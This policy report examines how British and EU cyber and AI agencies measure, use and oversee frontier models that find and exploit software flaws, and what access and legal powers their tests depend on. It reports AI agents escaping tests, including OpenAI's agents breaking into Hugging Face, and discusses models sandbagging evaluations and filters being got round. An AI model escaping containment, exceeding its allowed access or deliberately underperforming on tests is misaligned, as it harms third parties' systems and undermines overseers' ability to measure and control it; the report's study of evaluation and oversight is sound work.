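# The UK National Cyber Security Centre and the EU Agency for Cybersecurity in the evaluation of frontier AI vulnerability tools

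## AI tools that find software flaws, and the British and European agencies concerned

During 2026 some frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, became so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws that the American companies that make them limited who could use those abilities. Software with such flaws runs worldwide, including in British hospitals and European power grids. The public bodies that look after its security outside the United States, chiefly the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA), have therefore had to work out whether they can test these models, use them, or influence who else gets access.

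### From flaw to exploit to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone break its security. Many are small mistakes. For example, a programmer might write code to handle messages from the internet and forget to check one number in them. The code could run without trouble for twenty years because every real message carries a sensible number. If someone then sends an absurd number, the machine crashes or, worse, runs the sender's commands.

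An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, and turning a vulnerability into an exploit can take a lot of work. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the American AI company Anthropic, describes a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to play video. The flaw could crash a program, but the researchers thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Serious attacks often chain several flaws together, using one to get a foothold and others to gain more control.

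A patch is a change to the code that removes a flaw. The software's maker writes and publishes it, and then every owner of an affected machine has to install it, which can take months or never happen. *Mythos And AI Hacking* (Vickers, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that in companies with more than 1,000 employees, an average of 45 per cent of the vulnerabilities discovered in a year remain unfixed. It also cites a British government review that classed 28 per cent of central government's systems in 2024 as legacy technology, meaning old systems for which patches may no longer be available.

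It matters a great deal who learns of a flaw first. Until the software's maker knows of the flaw and has been able to fix it, the flaw is a zero-day, and even diligent owners have no patch to install. A researcher who finds one can tell the maker privately, and the maker may then release a patch before any attacker learns of the flaw, but an attacker who finds it first can use it until someone notices.

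Attackers can still exploit a flaw after the patch is published. They can compare the new code with the old, see where the flaw was, and build an exploit that works against everyone who has not yet updated. A tool that finds flaws faster favours whoever has it first, and one that also speeds up building exploits makes slow patching more dangerous.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

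On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that does both, Claude Mythos Preview. It withheld the model from the public and set up a restricted access programme, which gives a model only to approved users. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first users were eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to search for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, which anyone may read and volunteers often maintain, and fix what they found. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

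In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 6 October it said that members would move into one tier of the Cyber Verification Program, a broader scheme to which qualifying security teams can apply.

Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws was only part of the reason for holding it back. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by its ability to turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an exploit and combine those into complete attacks. The most striking evidence from Anthropic comes from tests on the Firefox browser. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred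 attempts. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview and got 181 working exploits.

They also ran both models against roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each could cause on a five-step scale, where the fifth step means complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth step on ten fully patched targets.

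The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw that would have let anyone crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic engineers with no security training also set the model to work overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

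Older tools include fuzzers, which feed a program millions of random inputs and watch for a crash. Automated tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem. Mythos Preview, by contrast, is a general model that also writes software and answers questions. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train it to find flaws, and they attribute this skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

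If they are right, any company whose models get good enough at programming should expect the same result, whether or not the company wants it. This also makes the model awkward for a cyber agency to evaluate, because the agency is used to judging security products with a single purpose.

### What outsiders have checked

In April Anthropic claimed to have found "thousands" of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In a May progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), it said that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the top two grades. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. Anthropic's own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects had produced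 23,019 candidates, of which the model itself rated 6,202 as high or critical.

The figure of ten thousand is the hardest to check. Anthropic published it without most of the details, because details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called this reliance on trust a big problem and found something "fishy" in data that showed so many flaws and so few patches. Anthropic has partly addressed this by publishing cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, for many of its findings. Once it reveals the details of a finding, anyone can confirm that it had them when it published the hash, but until then the hash is not evidence that the flaw is real or serious.

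The evidence is better for open-source software. Anthropic engaged six outside security firms to reproduce the findings. By May the firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic had assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6 per cent were real, but only 62.4 per cent deserved either rating. Anthropic (2026) gave counts for 2 November on its public dashboard, covering all severity grades and several of its models. The number of candidate flaws had risen to 37,966. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2 per cent of those valid.

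Software maintainers provide a more independent check on the findings. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to them by that date, and they had patched 629, about one in eight. The company calls the number of patches a more reliable measure than its reviewers' verdicts. The rest are not necessarily false. More than half of the reports had gone out without outside review, but many maintainers were also short of time, and in May some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

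The claims look weakest on severity. For the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's disclosure records in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had graded, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. He also cited curl, a widely used data transfer tool, where five reported findings yielded one confirmed vulnerability. Anthropic's own tallies also differed, with 421 patched findings on its dashboard and 202 in its ledger.

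In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that Anthropic's contractors gave exactly the same grade as the model in 89 per cent of 198 cases, so the grades seem to depend a good deal on who assigns them. An agency that planned its work around the model's grades would prepare for nearly twice as many emergencies as Garrity's maintainers saw.

The main outside check on the model's ability to attack comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute reported that the model was the first to complete its simulated takeover of a company network from start to finish, though the network had no active defenders. This result supports the direction of Anthropic's claims, but the Firefox numbers still come only from Anthropic.

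### OpenAI's models and the "Critical" rating

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Three months later, OpenAI gave one of its models the highest cyber rating in its safety rules.

OpenAI grades its models under its Preparedness Framework, and in February 2026 it treated a model as "High" in cyber security for the first time. By June, according to Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion*, it was testing GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model specialised for security work, with selected users. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, was also rated High. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for Astra, a coming general model. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed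 the Critical rating.

A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from beginning to end.

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws. Because the model's training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI put together a test of 20 more recent ones in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days. In sessions led by human experts, it built an attack that ran commands on the host computer after a hardened browser opened a file.

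OpenAI planned a wide release with safeguards (the training, filters and account checks that stop a model from helping with harmful requests). It reserved the advanced cyber abilities at first for a small group of testers and later for users of its Daybreak Blue programme. Approved defenders and ordinary customers therefore use the same general model under different restrictions.

OpenAI assigned the rating itself, using its own definition, which contains words like "many" and "hardened" that another assessor could interpret differently.

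### The agencies

Britain set up the NCSC in 2016 to advise government, companies and the public on cyber security and to help them through serious attacks. It started with about 700 staff and is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which employs some 7,000 people and answers to the Foreign Secretary. GCHQ spies on foreign communications as well as protecting British ones, so it can have its own uses for a software flaw that nobody else knows about.

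The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the UK government body that tests frontier models. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and has more than a hundred technical staff. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026. On 22 July the government announced that it would divide that department's functions among other departments. It assigned AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, in its fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*.

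The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), published in September, reflects the institute's move. In October the institute's website still described it as a directorate of its old department, which probably explains some of the confusion. The fact sheet lists no change for the NCSC, so the institute, which tests AI models, and the NCSC, which is responsible for cyber defence, answer to different ministers.

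ENISA, founded in 2004 and based in Athens, is much smaller than the NCSC, with a little over a hundred staff. It advises EU institutions and member states, runs exercises and helps write security certification schemes. A board of national and Commission representatives oversees it, and it has no backing from an intelligence service.

The European Commission created its AI Office in 2024 to supervise general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, and the office had grown to more than 125 staff by 2025. It focuses on the companies that make the models, while ENISA works on the security of the networks and products that Europeans use.

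Much of the practical defence falls to national computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs). EU law requires every member state to have at least one. They receive reports of attacks and vulnerabilities, warn those at risk and help with repairs. Some are small teams and others are part of large agencies, and each answers to its own government. Ireland's CSIRT is part of its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), under the Department of Justice, Home Affairs and Migration. In its *National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) statement on Anthropic’s Mythos Preview model*, the Irish NCSC approved of the restricted release but urged developers to widen access to trusted government partners and to involve national CSIRTs. It relied only on Anthropic's published material because the model was not available for independent testing.

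## Measuring a model, using it and overseeing its maker: three jobs and the law behind each

A government agency with access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview can test how good it is at hacking, or use it to look for vulnerabilities in the government's own computers. It can also examine the company that made the model, and much of that work does not require access to the model. People call all three jobs "evaluating", but each requires different skills and legal powers, and an agency that has done one may have learned very little about the other two.

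### The question behind each job

Measuring a model, or capability evaluation, shows what the model can do. Testers give it tasks whose answers they already know, such as finding old flaws in a familiar program or attacking a simulated company network like the one AISI used. They record how far it gets and how much help it needs. The result describes the model, so it matters to anyone who might be attacked with it, whatever systems they run.

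An organisation can use a model to find flaws in its own systems. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that frontier models found more than 400 flaws in public sector IT during a series of hackathons run by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, and that the government then patched them. This made those systems safer, which a test score does not do. But the number of flaws found is a poor measure of the models' ability. Nobody knows how many flaws there were to begin with, so 400 could be nearly all of them or a small part, and a mediocre model would also find plenty in badly maintained systems.

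Overseeing the maker means checking whether a company runs its restricted access programme responsibly. For Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the overseer has to check how the company chooses members, how hard its safeguards are to get around, and what happens to the flaws that it and its members find. Most of the evidence is in the company's files, such as applications, refusals, usage logs and incident reports. Measuring the model helps with part of this job, because a tester can attack the safeguards and see whether they hold. But even a perfect test would not show whether the company had approved a careless customer or ignored a report of misuse.

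If a national agency ran Mythos Preview on its country's hospital systems for a year and found hundreds of flaws, it still would not learn whether the model can take over a well-defended network, or who else has it. The agency would also have become a customer with something to lose in a dispute with Anthropic, which is one reason to give oversight to a different body.

### What British law allows the NCSC

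Using a model requires the least legal authority, since a ministry may search its own network with any tool it can lawfully obtain. Legal questions arise when one body wants to search another's systems, and they become serious when it wants something from an unwilling company.

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, whose functions Parliament set out in section 3 of the *Intelligence Services Act 1994*. GCHQ's intelligence function allows it to monitor, make use of or interfere with electronic signals and the equipment that produces them. The NCSC's public work fits the advice function, which allows GCHQ to give "advice and assistance" about languages, cryptography and other matters relating to the protection of information.

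Parliament has widened the range of people GCHQ may advise. The original wording, reproduced in GUARDINT's *Intelligence Services Act 1994* (1994), let it advise the armed forces, government departments and any other organisation chosen in a way the prime minister specified. Since 13 February 2017, the amended *Intelligence Services Act 1994* has let it advise other organisations, individuals and the general public, in Britain or abroad, wherever it considers this appropriate. The NCSC can therefore help a hospital, a software company or a foreign government with flaws that a model has found. The Act lets GCHQ use its intelligence function only for national security, for economic well-being in relation to people abroad, or against serious crime, but it does not restrict advice to those purposes.

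These general words cover measuring a model and using it reasonably well. The NCSC can hardly advise anyone about the threat from a model without studying what the model does, and searching a department's systems at its request is assistance in the ordinary sense. Under section 4, which matters once GCHQ holds a model's findings, GCHQ's director must have arrangements to ensure that it obtains only the information its functions require and discloses information only for those functions or for criminal proceedings.

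Section 3 describes what GCHQ may do and puts no duty on anyone else, so it gives the NCSC no power to oversee a model's maker. If OpenAI declined to give the NCSC a model, or to explain how it picks the users of its cyber programme, it would not breach the section. The NCSC can ask for both and has expertise to offer in return, but the advice function does not let it require either.

### AISI and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

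AISI has even less basis in law. The Sunak government's policy paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the institute "is not a regulator", would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model and would not declare any system safe. It would set up channels for sharing information with companies and others "on a voluntary basis". The paper's main argument for a state body was that companies were largely testing their own models and no outsider could verify the results. It added that only governments can run tests that touch on national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge.

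The government thus designed AISI to measure models with their makers' agreement, which leaves it exposed to decisions made elsewhere. Muncaster reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from access to frontier models, and that by October AISI had resumed its tests, including a test of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In the meantime, AISI had no power under British statute to demand access.

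The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could change some of this. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced amendments to help protect organisations from AI-powered attacks and "loss-of-control" risks, which arise when an AI system acts in ways its operators did not intend and cannot readily stop. He said they would cover identifying and reporting serious incidents and near misses, reducing AI-driven risk in essential services, and making sure somebody can properly review serious AI incidents. The Bill had not become law when he spoke, and the government was still working out many of the details.

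Carla Baker, who directs UK policy at the security company Palo Alto Networks, told Muncaster that the success of mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covers, what counts as "frontier" and how the law defines an incident. Britain will have started to oversee AI developers if they have to report incidents. If only hospitals, power companies and similar organisations have to, the government will hear about accidents from the victims, some of whom will not know that an AI agent was involved. Baker also noted that companies had disclosed several such breaches months after they happened, and argued that reporting would achieve little unless somebody also monitors agents while they run.

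Narayan's announcement, as Muncaster reports it, included no power to make developers hand over models for testing or to inspect how they choose their users. Even with the amendments, AISI would probably still need a developer's consent to test its model.

### ENISA's tasks

ENISA works under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, Regulation 2019/881. It helps EU institutions and member states assess how digital risks are changing, as Bénin Web TV's *IA : l’ENISA teste GPT-6 Astra et Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes. Article 9 of the regulation includes the analysis of emerging technologies and their effects on cyber security, which is a natural basis for measuring a frontier model. The regulation gives ENISA no power to demand a model from an AI company or to fine the company.

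ENISA also has a practical reason to measure models. It rated the cyber threat to the EU as "substantial" for the two years to July 2026, but Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) notes that this rating does not yet account for AI, because ENISA is still evaluating its impact. In a survey for the same assessment, 45 per cent of IT service management providers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. Testers can show how dangerous that delay has become by measuring how quickly a model builds exploits for published flaws.

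In January 2026 the Commission proposed a second Cybersecurity Act to replace the 2019 regulation. ENISA still described it as a proposal in its November report on the state of cyber security in the EU, according to TRT Haber's *AB Siber Güvenlik Ajansı*, so ENISA's tasks under the 2019 regulation continue to apply. The Commission's 2026 *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* is meant to support safe use of AI and strengthen Europe's cyber security, but as a policy statement it cannot give the agency new legal powers.

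### The AI Act: who must test, and who may

In the EU, the European Commission and its AI Office oversee the makers. The AI Act puts basic duties on every company that makes a general-purpose model, and heavier ones on those whose models carry "systemic risk", roughly meaning that they are so capable they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Four articles matter here, as does who acts under each.

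| Article | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | The company | It tests its own model, reduces systemic risks, reports serious incidents and protects the model |
| 91 | The Commission | It requests documents and information |
| 92 | The AI Office, or experts whom the Commission appoints | They evaluate the model themselves |
| 101 | The Commission | It fines the company |

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists the duties in Article 55. A company must evaluate its model, including through adversarial tests, which are organised attempts to find its weak points and ways to misuse it. It must also assess and reduce the risks, document serious incidents and report them to the authorities, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have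 signed, offers one way to show compliance.

These duties plainly cover the safeguards in a restricted access programme and any serious incidents. The choice of users could count as a way to reduce risk, in which case the Commission can ask about it, but none of the duties specifies whom a company must admit or refuse. Flaws that a model finds in other companies' products fall mostly under other laws.

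Article 91, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), lets the Commission request the documents that a company has drawn up under the Act, or any further information needed to judge compliance. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and a scientific panel of independent experts can ask the Commission to send a request. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, as the law-firm commentary in Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

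The European Commission's *Article 92* goes further and lets the AI Office test the model on either of two grounds. The office may evaluate a model to check compliance when the answers to an Article 91 request are insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, without first sending an Article 91 request. In either case, it must consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. It can request access through an API, the channel other software uses to send questions to a model, or by further means, including source code.

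In July the European Commission settled the practical details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. When the Commission requests access by decision, it must specify the technical means, the components and the time limit. It can ask for the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and for as much access as the company's own employees have. The company may not impose restrictions that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did, so that the company cannot work out the test and prepare for it.

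The rules on experts are strict as well. The Commission has to look at shared ownership, staff and resources before it appoints an expert, and at any contracts with the model's maker or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. These checks could cause difficulties, because the people who know most about testing frontier models often do paid work for the companies that make them. The Commission normally picks experts after an open call, though it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

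Article 101 lets the Commission back its requests with fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company can be fined for refusing access under Article 92. The procedure is slow, because the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows a breach, it can act sooner by ordering interim measures, including keeping the model off the market.

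The duties on companies have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies have longer to comply for models they released before 2 August 2025, but the extra time does not apply to Anthropic's Mythos Preview or OpenAI's Astra, which both appeared in 2026.

It is less clear whether the Act covers a model before its release. In July OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Some lawyers think the Act applies only to models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but would do so once a model left its test environment and affected the EU market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* adds that the Act generally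 exempts testing before release, but not testing under real-world conditions. If the lawyers are right, the Commission's oversight starts rather late, because a model can attack other people's systems before it is sold. Punto Informatico adds that the Commission's broad reading could lead to its first legal disputes with the companies.

### The information requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mondaq's commentary dates them to 29 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, gives 24 August. Unless different requests went out on different days, the 24th is more likely, because the 29th was a Saturday.

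Accounts differ on which companies received which requests. According to Mondaq's commentary, the Commission sent one set, on safety, security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release, to recipients it did not name. It sent the other set, on transparency and copyright, to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48 instead linked the 30 companies to safety and security measures. Mätzler writes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" and that makers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

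All this was oversight, and the AI Office did it entirely in writing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored the models once they were on the market (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). By November the Commission was analysing the replies.

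In the autumn the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about particular incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests. On 6 November it sent them further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which of the incidents had taken place in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

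That last remark points to the limit of Article 91, since a company can answer every question honestly and still leave out an incident it has not noticed. To find such incidents, the Commission would need its own tests or independent monitoring, and it had not announced an Article 92 evaluation of either company. Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that investigations can follow. Hardwareluxx reported that, as of October, the Commission had found no breach of the Act and that it was not public whether the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic were simple requests or formal decisions.

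### ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier announced that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview that Anthropic also restricts to approved partners. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) quotes him as saying that the agency "has been granted access" after "constructive engagement with Anthropic". ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI rates Critical.

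Article 55 of the AI Act obliges a company whose model has systemic risk to test that model itself. Article 92 lets the AI Office and the Commission test a model without the company's consent, but it does not mention ENISA. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* is therefore wrong to say that Article 55 allows regulators to examine such models, and to present ENISA's tests as an early example of the Act in practice. The mistake is understandable, because an EU body was testing two of the most capable hacking models in existence less than six weeks after the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

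*L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026) mixed the jobs in another way. Its summary attributed the tests to the EU's wish to improve its own security, which sounds like using the model, but also announced that the "enquête" (inquiry) was beginning, which sounds like overseeing its maker.

The best evidence suggests that ENISA was measuring what the models can do. ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026) reports that in October the agency was also testing models from the French company Mistral, and that a spokesperson said it was particularly interested in their ability to identify, fix and exploit vulnerabilities. The statement concerned Mistral, so applying it to Mythos 5 and Astra is an inference, but a small one, because it would be odd for ENISA to test the stronger American models for different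 abilities. None of these reports describes ENISA using the models to search EU networks or examining how Anthropic and OpenAI choose their users.

No public source shows a formal Article 92 evaluation. Regnier named no legal basis and described something the company had agreed to. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had accepted ENISA's access in principle in June, about two months before the Commission could have enforced a demand. A formal evaluation would also have required the Commission to consult the AI Board and, presumably, to appoint ENISA's staff as independent experts if they were to carry it out, but nobody has reported either step.

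The Commission might have taken those steps in private, since it did not name the companies that received its August requests about safety. But a spokesman announcing the tests had little reason to leave out the first use of a new legal power. More plausibly, the power helped without being used, because Anthropic knew during the negotiations that the Commission had said it would seek access to models if necessary. Their "constructive engagement" could even have included the structured dialogue that Article 92 mentions, but such a dialogue comes before a request for access and is not an evaluation.

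Under Article 92 the Commission can specify what it needs and object to restrictions that hinder its tests, whereas ENISA has the version that each company agreed to provide. The Next Web noted that neither Anthropic nor the Commission had disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA has. An outside reader therefore could not tell whether a low score reflected a weaker model or stronger safeguards.

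If ENISA found something alarming, it could tell the AI Office, which could then open its own evaluation on the ground of systemic risk. ENISA itself could not order Anthropic or OpenAI to act. The AI Office has begun to prepare for such evaluations. Mätzler reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. But the office reportedly started enforcement with a team of 36 people, so it would probably have to borrow testers for a full evaluation of a model like Astra, and ENISA would be an obvious place to find them.

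## What access to a model consists of

A developer that gives an agency access to a model makes at least nine choices. It decides which version the testers get, which safeguards stay on, and how much of the model's inner workings they can see. It also decides where the model runs, how much computing power and time the testers have, and what its engineers tell them. The last two choices are who can read the testers' prompts and results, and what the testers may publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, notes that all this is still at the developer's discretion, and that outsiders often can only send the model questions and read its answers.

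### The version

An agency can test a model before its release, while it is in use, or after the company has replaced it. If an older version can break into a network, its successor very probably can too, but the successor may also succeed where the older version failed. Anything ENISA found Mythos 5 unable to do is therefore weak evidence about Mythos 5.1, which the agency did not receive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

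Testing a model before release can give a warning before customers have it, but the developer may still be changing the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that a model can change so much in the last four weeks before release that the testers examine something the public never gets. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK AI Security Institute published before taking its present name in February 2025, considered doing most of the testing on "proxy" models, which are ready earlier and similar to the final one, but left open how to define "similar". After release, other researchers can repeat a test only if the company keeps the tested version running.

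### Safeguards on and off

An agency needs to test a model both with and without its safeguards to work out how much protection they provide. Tests without safeguards show what someone could do with the model if they had stolen it or found a way round its filters, while tests with safeguards show what an ordinary customer could do. The AI Security Institute asked for both versions, with the ability to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples the tester chooses. A restricted access programme adds a third configuration, because approved users may get looser filters than the public. Tests of the other two configurations don't show what a dishonest approved user could do with this one.

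An agency that tests only the safeguarded version of a model risks missing a dangerous ability. Suppose that a model with no restrictions builds a working exploit in 30 per cent of attempts, and that an agency tries ten times. The chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. If safeguards block nine attempts in ten at random, the success rate falls to 3 per cent, and the chance that all ten fail rises to 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 per cent. The agency would need nearly 120 attempts to bring that chance back down to 3 per cent.

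Real safeguards do not work at random, and a filter may stop every request of a kind it recognises. More attempts would then not help the agency, but an attacker who found wording that got past the filter would have the full 30 per cent success rate. Testers who can see which attempts the filter stopped can exclude them from the count, but in the example this would leave about one unblocked attempt. Worse, safety training may lead a model to give a weak answer instead of openly refusing, and from outside this looks the same as inability.

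### Answers, reasoning and internals

Researchers divide access into three levels by depth. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the "chain of thought", the reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. Testers who see only a weak final answer have to guess whether the model could have done better, but the reasoning may show that it had a workable plan and dropped it.

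Grey-box access adds some information about the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and usually the ability to fine-tune it. Testers can use these probabilities to estimate how often a model would give a certain answer, instead of asking the model hundreds of times, though this presumably helps more with short questions than with an attack that takes thousands of steps. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed.

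White-box access lets testers see and alter all of the model's internal activity. Charnock and colleagues expect it to give the most accurate results, partly because testers could look for signs that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test ("sandbagging"). Their evidence comes from models that anyone can download. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model, so the benefit for a model like Mythos 5 or Astra is a reasonable guess.

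Even evaluators with deep access cannot prove that a model is harmless. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound, because somebody may later find a better way to use the model. They accept that fine-tuning might overcome sandbagging where people have examples to train on, such as known vulnerabilities. But it cannot reveal an ability to find kinds of flaw that no human has yet discovered, which are the kinds a cyber agency would most want to know about.

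### Computing, time and the developer's help

How much a test reveals also depends on the effort put into it. Barnett and Thiergart cite GPT-4 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, which at first exploited only 5 per cent of the flaws of one common type in a standard test. Other researchers built better software around the same model, giving it tools and a way of working. It then exploited 71 per cent of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

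A developer's own engineers are likely to know such tricks. The AI Security Institute therefore asked for regular technical discussions with the staff most experienced in testing the model, and for the company's internal results. If its score was far below the company's, the institute would know that it had probably missed something. Testers sometimes accept less. Charnock and colleagues mention that METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, received an assurance from OpenAI that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This is useful, but METR can't tell from it how close the two sets of results were.

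Information from the developer also helps testers avoid overestimating a dangerous ability. If the training data included a flaw and its exploit, a model may just be reproducing the exploit. OpenAI built its test of 20 recent V8 flaws for this reason. An outside agency can do the same if it knows when the training data ends. Testers can also overestimate an ability by tuning their prompts on the tasks they use for scoring, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

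Testers need enough computing power to repeat attempts and let long ones finish. Anthropic's findings in OpenBSD took a thousand runs, so an agency that could run only ten might well have found nothing. Scores in AISI's tests have risen with the computing budget. An agency that spends much less on computing than a hostile state would is therefore measuring the danger from attackers with smaller budgets.

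Time limits what kinds of test are possible at all. The AI Security Institute described three tiers:

- Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. The institute itself rated their accuracy as low.
- Tests with some manual work, such as devising new ways round the safeguards, take one to two weeks.
- Full sessions with expert attackers, and sometimes studies of how much the model helps people, can take several weeks.

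In 2025 AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. To use such short periods well, AISI designs its tests, and even drafts its reports, before the model arrives. An agency that is new to this work, as ENISA appears to be, would learn less in the same week.

### What the EU's Code of Practice asks for

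The voluntary code that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have signed under the AI Act turns several of these items into commitments. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies must have independent external evaluators test models with systemic risk and give them "adequate access, information, time, and other resources". Where appropriate, this includes chains of thought, internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter also mentions computing budgets and engineering support, and gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most risks and methods. Once a model is on the market, companies must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to its most capable version and the matching version with the fewest safeguards.

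A company is exempt from using outside evaluators if it has searched properly and found none who are qualified, or if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. To use the second exemption, it must show that the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant tests, apart from minor increases. This could conflict with advertising the new model as better at hacking.

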